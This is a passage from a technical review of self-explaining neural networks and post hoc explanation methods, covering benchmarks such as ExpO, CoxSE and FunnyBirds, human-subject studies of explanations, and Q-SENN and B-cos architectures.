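Plumb and colleagues tested ExpO against SENN on a breast cancer data set, with ten trials for each model. They trained ExpO with two weights, one tuned for accuracy and a much larger one that lowered ExpO's accuracy to SENN's level. Stability is the average squared distance between the explanations of an input and of its neighbours, so lower is better in the last two columns.

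| Model | Explanation | Accuracy | Neighbourhood fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpO, tuned for accuracy | LIME | 99% | 0.1 | 0.0024 |
| ExpO, over-regularised | LIME | 92% | 0.0035 | 0.000024 |
| SENN | LIME | 92% | 0.013 | 0.00075 |
| SENN | its own | 92% | 0.000031 | 0.0021 |

SENN made about eight times as many errors as the tuned ExpO model, and Plumb and colleagues conclude that SENN's design seriously impaired its accuracy. However, the standard error of SENN's accuracy is 3.3 percentage points, so individual runs must have differed by around ten points, and a few failed runs could account for much of the gap. The table also includes ExpO at two penalty strengths but SENN at only one, and a smaller λ might have made SENN more accurate.

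In the 2019 workshop version of the paper, Plumb and colleagues make a similar claim about images and report an accuracy of roughly 97% for SENN on MNIST. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reported 98.7% with their strongest penalty, and the Amsterdam reproduction reached 98.9%, so the lower figure probably reflects one particular training run or setting.

With both models at 92% accuracy, LIME's explanations scored better on the ExpO model than on the SENN. They were about 30 times better on stability, a difference well beyond the noise. They were also nearly 4 times better on fidelity, but with standard errors of 0.0037 and 0.0045, that difference could be due to chance on LIME's results alone. The other post hoc method tested, MAPLE, learns from the data which inputs count as neighbours. It showed a clearer advantage for the ExpO model, with a fidelity score of 0.0014 against 0.014 for the SENN.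 A training penalty can thus make a black box at least as easy to explain post hoc as a SENN.

But nobody who builds a SENN needs LIME to explain it. SENN's own explanation had about 1/400 of the error of LIME's explanation of the same SENN, though it was nearly three times less stable. Compared with LIME on the over-regularised ExpO model, it was about 100 times better on fidelity and 90 times worse on stability. These results are "generally comparable", as Plumb and colleagues call them, only if the gain in fidelity cancels the loss in stability, and a reader who needs accurate predictions of nearby outputs has no reason to weigh the two equally.

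SENN's advantage in fidelity comes mostly from matching the model's output at the input being explained. LIME's point fidelity on SENN was 0.012, almost the same as its neighbourhood fidelity of 0.013, so most of its error was already present at that input, where its line missed the output. A SENN's terms add up to its output, so its explanation can't make this error. Shifting LIME's line to pass through the output would remove most of the difference without changing its weights. On the over-regularised ExpO model, LIME's two fidelity values are equal at the reported precision, so LIME's weights may be about as good as SENN's.

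These models output probabilities, and neighbourhood fidelity is a squared error. Plumb and colleagues describe MAPLE's score of 0.039 on the tuned ExpO model as an error of around 4% and consider it probably acceptable. But the square root of 0.039 is 0.20, so a typical error is about 20 percentage points. For LIME on the same model, it is 32 points. The accurate black box was therefore still hard to explain, and only the version that was seven points less accurate had small errors. On this data set, both routes to a good explanation reduced accuracy.

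### Survival times

*CoxSE* (Alabdallah, Hamed and colleagues, 2024) compared a SENN with a black box on predicting how long people survive. In the Cox model, the standard model for this problem, the hazard (the momentary risk of death at time t) is h₀(t)·exp(f(x)), where h₀ is a baseline shared by everyone and f is a weighted sum of a person's features. DeepSurv replaces f with an ordinary neural network, and CoxSE replaces it with a SENN on raw features.

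This problem suits a SENN. A SENN without an offset has to output 0 when all features are 0, which can make its predictions worse in ordinary regression. It does no harm here, because adding a constant to f multiplies everyone's hazard by the same number, and the baseline hazard can absorb that.

Accuracy is measured by concordance, the percentage of pairs in which the person with the higher predicted risk dies first. Guessing gives 50. One data set in the table is artificial, with f = 3x₀² + 2x₁² + x₂² + 3x₀x₁. The other two are real: FLCHAIN covers 7,874 people and includes a blood test, and SEER covers 458,117 cancer patients.

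| Model | Artificial data with interaction | FLCHAIN | SEER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox model | 50.01 | 78.33 | 80.05 |
| CoxNAM, an additive model | 70.84 | 78.59 | 83.86 |
| DeepSurv | 77.92 | 78.45 | 84.35 |
| CoxSE | 77.93 | 78.57 | 84.37 |

CoxSE matched the black box everywhere. CoxNAM gives each feature its own small network and adds the results, so it can't represent the product x₀x₁. In a further experiment that gradually strengthened this kind of interaction, CoxNAM fell further and further behind, while CoxSE kept up with DeepSurv.

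On every data set except the purely linear one, tuning chose a gradient penalty strength of at most 0.00004. Unless the other terms of the loss were also tiny, the penalty can have had little influence on those data sets. The form of a SENN didn't reduce accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show how much a penalty strong enough to constrain the coefficients would have reduced it.

CoxSE's explanations were also more stable than SHAP's explanations of DeepSurv. Alabdallah and colleagues, who measured stability by the angle between the explanations of neighbouring inputs, credit the gradient penalty. A simpler possible cause is that CoxSE explains by coefficients, as does the linear Cox model, which was the most stable of all, whereas SHAP and CoxNAM explain by contributions, which vary between inputs even in a linear model. Converting CoxSE's coefficients to contributions before measuring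 the angle would show which cause is right, and so would testing a CoxSE trained without the penalty.

They did make this conversion for a different test, which compared each model's explanation with SHAP's explanation of the same model. For CoxSE, they multiplied each coefficient by the feature's value minus its mean, as SHAP does for a linear model, and compared the resulting feature rankings. On the real data, CoxSE's explanations matched its SHAP values much more closely than CoxNAM's did. On the linear data, CoxNAM ranked the features in the wrong order of importance. Alabdallah and colleagues conclude that an additive form does not guarantee valid explanations.

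The second half of this comparison is probably unfair to CoxNAM. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, note that the SHAP values of an additive model are known exactly: each is the output of that feature's part minus its average. Subtracting these averages should therefore make CoxNAM agree with SHAP almost perfectly, but the CoxSE paper describes subtracting a mean only for its SENN-type models. Suppose the two parts are 2x₀ + 5 and 3x₁ − 5, and both features have a mean of 0. At (1, 1) the raw parts are 7 and −2, but the SHAP values are 2 and 3. The constants cancel in the prediction, so training need not remove them, and they can reverse the ranking of the features, as they do here. Close agreement with SHAP is still a point in CoxSE's favour, because its form does not guarantee it.

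CoxSE was weaker at ignoring useless features. Alabdallah and colleagues compared the contributions of two useful features and eight pure-noise features in artificial data. The noise features contributed relatively less in CoxNAM than in CoxSE on medium-sized data sets, and about the same in both on very small and very large ones. Every coefficient in CoxSE depends on all ten features, so the noise features can also affect the useful features' terms. A stronger L1 penalty on the coefficients did not help CoxSE, though it helped a hybrid whose coefficients each depend on only one feature. The test did not include DeepSurv, so it shows CoxSE's weakness only relative to additive models, and CoxSE may be no worse than a black box with SHAP.

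### Benchmarks with a known answer

The comparisons so far mostly evaluate an explanation against another explanation or a linear fit. A benchmark can instead make meaningful changes to the input and record how the model's output changes. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) is a benchmark of this kind for images, and it can evaluate both built-in and post hoc explanations.

FunnyBirds contains 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 invented bird species. A computer draws each bird by attaching a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail to a neutral body. There are 4 beaks, 6 wings, 4 feet, 3 eyes and 9 tails, which makes 2,592 possible combinations, and each species is one of them. The viewpoint, lighting and background objects vary at random. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

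FunnyBirds uses computer-generated images, so it can redraw the same bird without its beak. The drop in the model's score estimates the beak's importance. Cutting the beak out of an ordinary photograph leaves a hole unlike anything in the model's training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. FunnyBirds avoids this problem by including birds with missing parts in the training data. When several species fit the remaining parts, all of them count as correct.

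This test is much harder for a SENN than setting a coefficient to zero, which a plain sum always passes. The concept encoder and the coefficient network both process the new image, so the drop in the score can differ from the contribution.

Hesse and colleagues convert every explanation to the same form, an importance for each of the five parts. For a heat map, this can be the sum of the values inside the part. Several tests then use these numbers:

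| Test | What a good explanation does |
|---|---|
| Single deletion | gives the parts importances that correlate with the falls in score |
| Preservation | names parts that are enough to keep the prediction |
| Deletion | names parts whose removal changes the prediction |
| Sufficient sets | covers a set of parts that identifies the species |
| Irrelevant parts | leaves out parts that don't matter |
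| Target sensitivity | highlights different parts for different species |

Suppose the beak and wings together identify a species, and an explanation names the beak and the tail. It covers one of the two identifying parts, so it scores 0.5. An explanation that names all five parts would score 1, so the benchmark has a separate test for irrelevant parts. It also records accuracy and whether the model ignores the background, because a model that reacts to everything could score high with an explanation that highlights everything.

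Hesse and colleagues ran 24 combinations of models and explanation methods. The models with built-in explanations that they discuss include ProtoPNet, which compares patches of an image with learned prototypes, and BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches. Their framework requires an explanation to match its own model's behaviour, which makes it more meaningful to compare a self-explaining model with a separate black box.

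Hesse and colleagues warn that some unfairness remains. A heat map and a prototype have different purposes, and there may be several reasonable ways to turn either into five numbers. A SENN's explanation has to be converted too. Its contributions can be used directly if the concepts are labelled "beak" or "tail". Otherwise, the builder first has to work out which part each concept responds to, and a poor match would count against the explanation even if the contributions were right.

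Deleting one part at a time also assumes that the parts act separately. If a model can recognise a species from its beak or its tail alone, removing just one may not change the prediction, and the benchmark would rate both as unimportant. An explanation that correctly identifies both as important would then score lower.

Another way to create a known answer is to plant a feature that the model does not use. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* to detect post hoc methods that work backwards from the output. In one case, the target is x₁·sin(x₂) and a third feature is random noise during training, so the model has no reason to rely on it. At test time, they make the third feature follow the model's output. The feature still has no real influence, so a good explanation should assign it no importance. LIME and SHAP often assigned importance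 to such features in tables, images and text.

The planted feature is a better test than the score Tan and colleagues build around it. One half of that score penalizes a feature's attribution for changing in step with the output when the feature changes. In the linear model 2x₁ + x₂, raising x₁ by 1 raises both its contribution and the output by 2, so the correct contribution would get the worst possible mark on this half.

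A builder can use the same trick on a SENN with raw features. Its coefficients can mislead even though they come from the model's own computation. As in the earlier example, a SENN can represent x₁ + x₂ as (1 + x₂)x₁ + (1 − x₁)x₂. It could also give an unused feature a term that another term cancels.

### The argument for not explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin thinks that for important decisions, people should stop making such comparisons and not use black boxes. Her 2019 paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* became the best-known statement of this view.

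One argument against post hoc explanation is that a simple explanation that agreed with the black box on every input could replace it. If the explanation disagrees somewhere, it is wrong there, and the person affected can't tell whether theirs is one of the wrong cases. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, add that post hoc explanations are incomplete, since they may list a few important variables without showing how the model combines them.

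The other part is empirical. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability must come at the expense of accuracy, and Zhong and colleagues point to sparse decision trees and rule sets that are about as accurate as black boxes. If interpretable models always predicted worse, a hospital might reasonably accept an imperfect explanation in return for fewer mistakes.

Supporters of post hoc methods can reply that these work with any model, so nobody has to give up accuracy. The survival results partly support both sides. On FLCHAIN, CoxNAM scored no lower than the black box, and even the plain Cox model was within 0.2 points of the black box. CoxNAM scored half a point lower than the black box on SEER and seven points lower on the artificial data with an interaction. Interpretable models therefore do not always lose accuracy, but some kinds do on some data, and only a test on the data in question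 can show whether they do.

ExpO is an alternative to both interpretable models and unmodified black boxes. Its improved explanations are still approximations, however, and the most accurate model in the breast cancer test had the worst explanations.

A commercial objection to faithful explanations is that competitors could use them to copy a company's model. Zhong and colleagues take this seriously because companies might otherwise keep using black boxes. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with an income below 5,000 dollars. It can tell a 19-year-old applicant that it refuses anyone aged 20 or under with an income below 5,000 dollars. This is true and covers the applicant's case, but it doesn't reveal that the lender also refuses older people with such incomes. Zhong and colleagues' method searches for short explanations of this kind that cover as few people as possible. This protects the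 lender, but the applicant might wrongly conclude that turning 21 would help.

Rudin's argument does not clearly favour SENNs. The rule in this example shows the applicant exactly what the model does for a whole group of people. A SENN's explanation guarantees only that certain terms add up to one score, and a network that nobody can interpret computes the coefficients in those terms. Zhong and colleagues want an explanation to reveal the reasoning behind a prediction, which a SENN does only for its last step.

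### When a local explanation carries information

Günther and colleagues ask what anyone can learn about a model from an explanation of a single input. They represent what a reader already knows as a set of functions that the model could be. The prediction at the input rules out some of these functions, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if the remaining set is less flexible than the set left by the prediction alone.

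Flexibility here means Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in the group fits labels of +1 or −1 assigned by coin toss to randomly chosen inputs. If the group fits random labels just as well after the explanation as before, it could still do almost anything at other inputs.

Suppose a model outputs 9 at x = 3 and has a slope of 6 there. If the reader knows that it is linear, the model must be 6x − 9, so its output at 3.5 is 12. If it can be any differentiable function, the output at 3.5 can be anything, because the slope may change completely just past 3. Günther and colleagues prove that gradient explanations are uninformative in this second case. If the reader knows instead that the slope changes by at most 2 for each unit of x, the output at 3.5 must lie within 2 × 0.5² / 2 = 0.25 of 12. The function x² reaches this limit, with an output of 12.25. In general,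 gradients are informative if both their size and their rate of change have a known bound, but a bound on their size alone is not enough.

The results for SHAP are more surprising, because SHAP takes account of the model's behaviour far from the input. It is informative for decision trees of limited depth but not for trees of any depth. The SHAP values at an input depend on the model's overall average and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can match that average and those outputs and still behave arbitrarily everywhere else. SHAP is also uninformative for additive models built from deep trees, even though it recovers each feature's contribution exactly.

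This last case shows a limit of the definition. An applicant who learns that income lowered the score by three points has learned something about this decision, even if the explanation reveals nothing about other applicants. Günther and colleagues reply to this objection that explanation methods themselves probe the model at other inputs, so their results should carry information about those inputs. Their reply is stronger for sensitivities than for contributions, because someone who asks what would happen with a higher income is asking about another input, and an uninformative explanation doesn't help answer that question.

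The theory covers post hoc methods, but the argument about gradients also applies to a SENN's coefficients. If the coefficient network can be any function, you can't infer the coefficients at an input of 3.001 from those at 3, even though the model uses its coefficients to compute the prediction.

Günther and colleagues offer a remedy for both kinds of model, in which the developer publishes each explanation with a radius and a guaranteed limit on how fast explanations change within it. If gradients are bounded, this makes gradient explanations informative. The local Lipschitz estimate that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use can't provide this guarantee because it is only a lower bound. A low gradient penalty at the training inputs doesn't provide it either. The developer would have to prove an upper bound, for instance by restricting the network's weights.

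Even a proven limit may be too loose to be useful. The theory classes an explanation as either informative or not, and doesn't measure how much information it carries. If the slope could change by a million for each unit of x, the explanation at 3 would still count as informative, even though it would only show that the output at 3.5 is within 125,000 of 12.

Günther and colleagues doubt that current post hoc explanations would satisfy the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. They would require the developer to state either that the model is simple or that the explanation also holds for similar inputs. By the same reasoning, a company that uses a SENN would have to give people one of these assurances too.

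## Testing whether people do better with built-in explanations

Fidelity and stability scores compare an explanation with a model, but they don't measure whether a person can understand the explanation and use it to make a decision. A list of 102 coefficients might predict a model's output at every nearby input and still be too long to use. An accurate explanation of a wrong prediction can also give the reader no reason to doubt the prediction.

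Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether SENN's explanations help people, so the available evidence comes from other models. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola assessed how understandable the explanations were by discussing example digits and a grid of typical images for each concept. According to *Q-SENN*, measuring interpretability for people still requires experiments with human subjects.

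### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs a task with a right answer. Researchers can ask people to make a decision with the model's help, predict the model's output, or change an input until the output reaches a target. Asking people how clear an explanation seems is not enough, because they can feel well informed and still answer wrongly. Good performance doesn't prove an explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned, so this kind of test complements tests of faithfulness.

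Some participants should see only the prediction, so that researchers can tell whether the explanation helped or the prediction alone did. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), a study with 1,150 participants, also had a group that saw an uninformative heat map, to check whether people concentrate harder when given something to look at. The uninformative map made people worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than having no explanation did.

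The test must also include cases the model gets wrong. If the model is always right, people do best by following it, so any persuasive explanation will look helpful. Wrong predictions can also come with plausible explanations. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), a score for the plausibility of heat maps separated correct alarms from false ones no better than guessing, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.484 and 0.524 for two networks. The distance of the model's output from its decision threshold did better, at 0.646 and 0.660.

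Getting the model to make enough errors can take some effort. For *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), the researchers wanted a task that people and the model would both do fairly well but imperfectly. They chose predicting which students would drop out of university. Simple models were right more than 95% of the time, so the researchers limited the model's training in the second round of the study.

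Finally, the models should be equally accurate, or people may do better with one of them just because its predictions are better. The strictest test uses only cases where all the models make the same prediction.

### The ExpO user study

Plumb and colleagues tested whether people benefit from ExpO, which trains a black box so that a linear explanation fits it well near each input. Participants had to move a model's predicted house price into a target range by changing one feature at a time by a fixed amount. After each change, they saw a new explanation with the expected effect of each feature. The screen showed two models side by side, one trained with ExpO and one without, with the same starting house for both. Labels such as "Item 7" replaced the feature names so that participants couldn't use their knowledge of houses.

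Plumb and colleagues recruited 60 people for five rounds each. They excluded anyone who had a round in the top 1% by number of steps, which they attributed to random clicking. This left 54 people.

| | ExpO model | Ordinary model | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps to the target | 8.00 | 11.45 | |
| People who found its explanations more useful | 28 | 11 | 15 |
| People who said it better matched their expectations | 26 | 11 | 17 |

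The difference in steps is statistically significant (p = 0.001), and so are the preferences (p = 0.012 and 0.042). Some people who preferred the ordinary model liked its large, unpredictable jumps, which sometimes landed in the target range.

Both models had post hoc explanations, so the study is evidence that better local fidelity helps people, but not that built-in explanations do. It also had no group without explanations, so people may have done better with the ExpO model because it was easier to steer. A simple program that chose its steps from the explanations alone also did better with the ExpO model. Having the program pick features at random instead would show how much of the gap comes from the models themselves.

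### Do visible coefficients help?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the simplest built-in explanation, the coefficients of a linear model. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Four groups each used a linear model with two or eight features and visible or hidden coefficients. A fifth group had no model. The models gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences between the four groups came from how the screen presented the model.

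People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model ($350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot) were the best at predicting its output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients. On ordinary apartments, people who adjusted the model's predictions were less accurate on average than the model itself, so following it would have helped them. People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients reported slightly more confidence in it, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but a second experiment with 750 people did not reproduce this difference.

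The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. People who could see the model's coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, which used prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran two more experiments to find the reason. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw any model, and visible coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, the harm returned, but it largely disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. They conclude that the extra numbers probably distracted people from the apartment itself. In the first two experiments, people were worst at predicting the model's output when they saw all eight coefficients.

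A SENN would probably be harder to use than these models. Its coefficients change from case to case, so people can't learn a fixed price per bathroom. The experiments did not include post hoc explanations, so they can't show whether SHAP values would distract people as much.

### Built-in and post hoc explanations side by side

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared post hoc and built-in explanations for image classifiers in 19 studies with 50 people each. The post hoc method was GradCAM, which produces heat maps. The models with built-in explanations were BagNet and ProtoPNet, which the FunnyBirds benchmark also covers, and ProtoTree, which arranges comparisons with prototypes in a decision tree.

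In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct one, with a 25% chance of guessing right. The images showed birds, and Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

| Result on bird images | GradCAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
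|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions that people accepted | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Correct class picked when the model was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Correct class picked when the model was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | not tested | not tested |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. GradCAM clearly outperformed the other methods when the model was right, but not when it was wrong. In those cases, people could still identify the class the model had chosen 53.6% of the time. GradCAM's heat maps thus helped people see which class the model had chosen, but not whether that choice was correct.

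Kim and colleagues also checked three automatic scores of how well a GradCAM heat map locates the object, and found almost no correlation with people's confidence in the prediction. These scores measure location, not fidelity, but the result is still a reason not to use any automatic score in place of a test with people.

People often can't see the similarities that the prototype models use to make predictions. Their ratings of how similar an image patch was to a prototype had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's similarity scores. This problem also matters for a SENN with prototypes as concepts.

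HIVE does not settle which kind of explanation is better. It had no group without explanations, because the names were hidden and such a group would have had no basis for answering. The methods also explained different models, and Kim and colleagues had to simplify the prototype explanations after pilot participants found them overwhelming. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the prototypes' activation values and grouped prototypes by class, which does not match how many of these models reach a decision.

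John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, made a more direct comparison. He asked 400 people in France to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan. One group got no explanation. Another got the points table of a logistic regression, which adds up points for each feature. The other two groups got post hoc explanations of a neural network, either Shapley values or the changes that would have reversed the decision (a counterfactual). The two models were about equally accurate. Each score below is the average number of correct answers to two questions:

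| Question | No explanation | Points table | Shapley values | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did this feature help or hurt? | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| How should you change the application? | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| What would happen with other values? | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

Shapley values were best for showing whether a feature had counted for or against an application, but they were hardly better than no explanation for the other two questions. This fits the difference between contributions, which Shapley values measure, and sensitivities. Even so, people who saw Shapley values felt more able to improve their application than people who saw no explanation.

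The points table did best in the last two rows, but this advantage may not hold for a SENN, whose coefficients are not fixed. The study also used only one loan application, so the result could depend on that case.

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, found no such advantage. They ran two studies with 168 people each, one with education workers and one with people from the property industry. Each person used a random forest, with or without SHAP, and either a linear regression or a decision tree. People were no better at predicting the output or naming the most important feature with the interpretable models than with the black boxes, and they found the interpretable models more confusing.

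Two aspects of the studies' design weaken this evidence against built-in explanations. All participants saw a ranking of the features that mattered most to the model overall, so even the black box without SHAP came with some explanation. Each participant also answered only one question of each type per model, so the studies could easily have missed a modest difference.

### Concepts that people can correct

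*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial of built-in explanations. In two studies with 705 people, participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or told two species of sparrow apart. The concept bottleneck model used six labelled concepts, such as "time pressure" or "striped chest". Each person judged ten items, and the model classified eight of them correctly.

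| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Prediction only | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Most of the gain came from showing people the prediction, and adding concepts made no significant difference to overall accuracy. But concepts helped with emails that the model got wrong. People who saw both the prediction and the concepts were right about these emails 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the prediction.

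About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. Excluding them raises that group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly better than with the prediction only (p = 0.049). The people who used the feature may have been more motivated, although Bogani and colleagues point out that the same exclusion made no difference for emails.

The recommendation is to use concepts that people can easily recognise, but a SENN's learned concepts are often hard to recognise. The trial didn't include post hoc explanations, so it can't show whether SHAP would have helped as much.

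### A study that would test a SENN

A direct test could give people a table with about eight familiar features, such as school records, and ask them to predict which students will fail. The researchers would train a SENN on the raw features and a black box of equal accuracy, ideally around 75%. They would then select 20 test cases on which both models make the same prediction, with 15 correct predictions and 5 wrong ones. Some cases should lie close to the decision boundary, where *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) found that people understood SHAP explanations less well.

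Participants would first judge all 20 cases without help, which gives a baseline for each person. They would then see the cases again with one of four kinds of help:

| Group | Model | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | either, since the predictions are the same | none |
| 2 | SENN | its own contributions |
| 3 | black box | SHAP values |
| 4 | SENN | SHAP values |

Groups 2 to 4 would see the same type of bar chart. Scaling the features to a mean of zero would let the SENN's contributions, like SHAP values, be measured from an average case. Comparing groups 2 and 3 answers the builder's practical question. Group 4 helps to explain the result, because a difference between groups 2 and 4 would come from the explanation, and a difference between groups 3 and 4 would come from the model.

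The main result would be the share of correct final answers, reported separately for cases where the model was right and where it was wrong. An explanation that makes people distrust every prediction would raise the share when the model is wrong and lower it when the model is right. Afterwards, participants would predict how their model's output changes when one feature changes, and the researchers would check the answers by running the model. A fifth group could see the SENN's coefficients as well as its contributions, because coefficients should help most with this task.

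If individual scores have a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, a study needs about 106 people per group to detect a 5-point difference between two groups with 80% power. Four groups of 110 people, each working for 20 minutes at HIVE's rate of 12 dollars an hour, would cost about 1,760 dollars. The researchers should recruit extra people, because Bogani and colleagues had to exclude about a tenth of the participants in one study and more than a third in the other.

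## Building the explanation into larger image and language models

The gradient penalty takes a lot of computation in larger models, and a low penalty doesn't rule out coefficients that change abruptly or determine the prediction on their own. Builders of larger models often restrict the form of the model instead. In their survey, Ji and colleagues contrast SENN's gradient-based constraint with the architectural constraint of the later B-cos networks, whose layers produce the coefficients without an extra loss term to enforce the constraint.

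Most image classifiers already have an additive form in their last layer, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of features. But ResNet50, a standard image network, has 2,048 of these features, each with a separate weight for every class, and few of the features mean anything to a person. A useful design also has to make the terms few, visible in the image or tied to a name.

### Q-SENN: few features and three possible weights

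Q-SENN, an image classifier, has no coefficient network. The weight that connects a feature to a class is the same for every image and can only be +α, 0 or −α, where α is a single number for the whole model. To build one, *Q-SENN* gives this procedure:

1. Train an ordinary network, with an extra loss term that discourages the features of a class from responding to the same part of the image.
2. Select 50 of its features.
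3. Fit a linear layer from these features to the classes, and keep only the largest weights, five per class on average.
4. Replace every remaining weight with the average size of them all, keeping its sign.
5. Freeze this layer, fine-tune the rest of the network, and repeat from step 3.

Suppose the fitted weights are 0.9, −0.7, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.04, and we keep the three largest in absolute value. Their absolute values average 0.7, so the new weights are 0.7, −0.7, 0.7, 0 and 0.

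When classes share features, those features tend to take on general meanings. A model with 200 bird species and five weights per species has 1,000 weights for 50 features, so each feature is used for 20 species on average. A feature that responded to only one species would be of little use for the others. In a published example, the five features for one species respond to the belly, crown, upper tail, upper wing and eye.

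The table gives test accuracies in percent, all with ResNet50. In the second column, each species has a typical background in the training images but not in the test images, so a model that relies on backgrounds fails.

| Model | Birds | Birds with misleading backgrounds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.7 | 39.4 | 76.1 |
| Concept bottleneck trained on labels | 82.2 | 36.9 | no labels |
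| Five features per class, unrestricted weights | 85.7 | 64.1 | 72.7 |
| Q-SENN | 85.9 | 67.3 | 74.3 |

Q-SENN loses 1.8 points on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and gains 28 points on images with misleading backgrounds. Repeating the cycle accounts for part of this gain, since a single pass reached 63.9%. The restriction to three weights doesn't explain the gain, because the full procedure reached 70.0% without it. But the restriction makes features behave more like yes-or-no concepts. On the bird images, the values of 80% of Q-SENN's features fell into two clear groups, compared with 53% without the restriction and 15% in the ordinary network.

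The features still have no names. To suggest them, the method uses CLIP, the vision-language model that also supplied labels for some concept bottlenecks, and picks whichever of 312 bird attributes CLIP scores highest in the images that activate a feature. In a ranking of the same attributes based on human labels, CLIP's choice came 43rd on average, while a random choice would come around 156th. This is good enough for a first guess at a name, but a person should check it.

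A model with fixed weights doesn't need the gradient penalty, because its coefficients don't change with the image. Each coefficient is the exact slope of the class score with respect to its feature, for changes of any size. There is also no coefficient network through which the answer could bypass the features. But all the complexity is now in the network that computes the features, and nothing in the design limits how fast the features change with the image, so the weights don't show how changing the pixels would affect the class score.

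### B-cos networks: a linear map down to the pixels

B-cos networks, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2022, extend the linear form to the pixels. An ordinary unit computes w·x, the weighted sum of its inputs. A B-cos unit has a weight vector w of length 1 and computes

(w·x)·|cos(x, w)|^(B−1)

The cosine is 1 when x points in the same direction as w and 0 when they are at right angles. With B = 1 the unit is an ordinary linear one. A larger B suppresses inputs that don't match the weights.

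If w = (1, 0), x = (3, 4) and B = 2, the weighted sum is 3, the length of x is 5 and the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6, so the output is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. This equals the input times the coefficients (0.6, 0). Similarly, a whole layer multiplies its input by a table of coefficients computed for that input. Stacking layers multiplies these tables, so the class score is a sum of coefficients times pixel values. Software can extract the coefficients for a class with one backward pass if it treats the cosines as constants.

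A ReLU network without bias terms also has an exact sum of this kind, with its gradient as the coefficients, but on photographs these gradients mostly look like noise. B-cos units behave differently because their output is limited. A weight vector of length 1 can't produce an output larger than the length of x, and it reaches that limit only if x points in the same direction. To give the correct class a high score, training therefore has to turn the weights towards patterns that occur in images of that class, so a picture of the coefficients tends to resemble the object.

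This pressure towards alignment takes the place of the gradient penalty, but it doesn't make the coefficients equal to the slopes. For the unit above, they compare as follows at (3, 4):

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.6 | 0 |
| Slope | 0.98 | −0.29 |
| Coefficient times input | 1.8 | 0 |
| Slope times input | 2.95 | −1.15 |

The contributions add up to 1.8 under both calculations. The coefficient of x₂ is zero, yet raising x₂ lowers the output because it turns the input further away from w. The gradient penalty for this unit would be 0.48. With B = 2, the penalty for a single unit is the cosine times the sine of the angle between x and w, so it is never more than 0.5 and is zero when x and w line up. B-cos coefficients therefore show how the score divides among the inputs, and a builder still needs to run the sensitivity test separately.

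Böhle and colleagues tested the contributions by arranging photographs of different classes in a grid and asking for the explanation of one class at a time. The score is the share of positive contributions that falls on the right photograph. In a grid of nine, an explanation spread evenly would score 11%. The networks' built-in explanations located the right photograph better than post hoc explanations of either the same networks or ordinary ones, and the networks' accuracy on ImageNet was similar to that of ordinary ones. *Q-SENN* also describes built-in maps of this type as localising more faithfully than post hoc maps such as GradCAM's.

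The grid avoids a common problem with localisation tests. If a model recognises ships by the water, a faithful map should highlight the water, but a test that accepts only the outline of the ship would score that map poorly. In the grid, the ship and its water are in the same photograph, so highlighting either counts as correct. But the test can't show whether the map is right within that photograph, and it doesn't check the slopes.

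Later versions apply the same principle to vision transformers and language models. For text, the explanation gives each input word's contribution to a score. It shows which words raised the score but not which concepts the model computed from them.

### Steerling-8B: named concepts before each word

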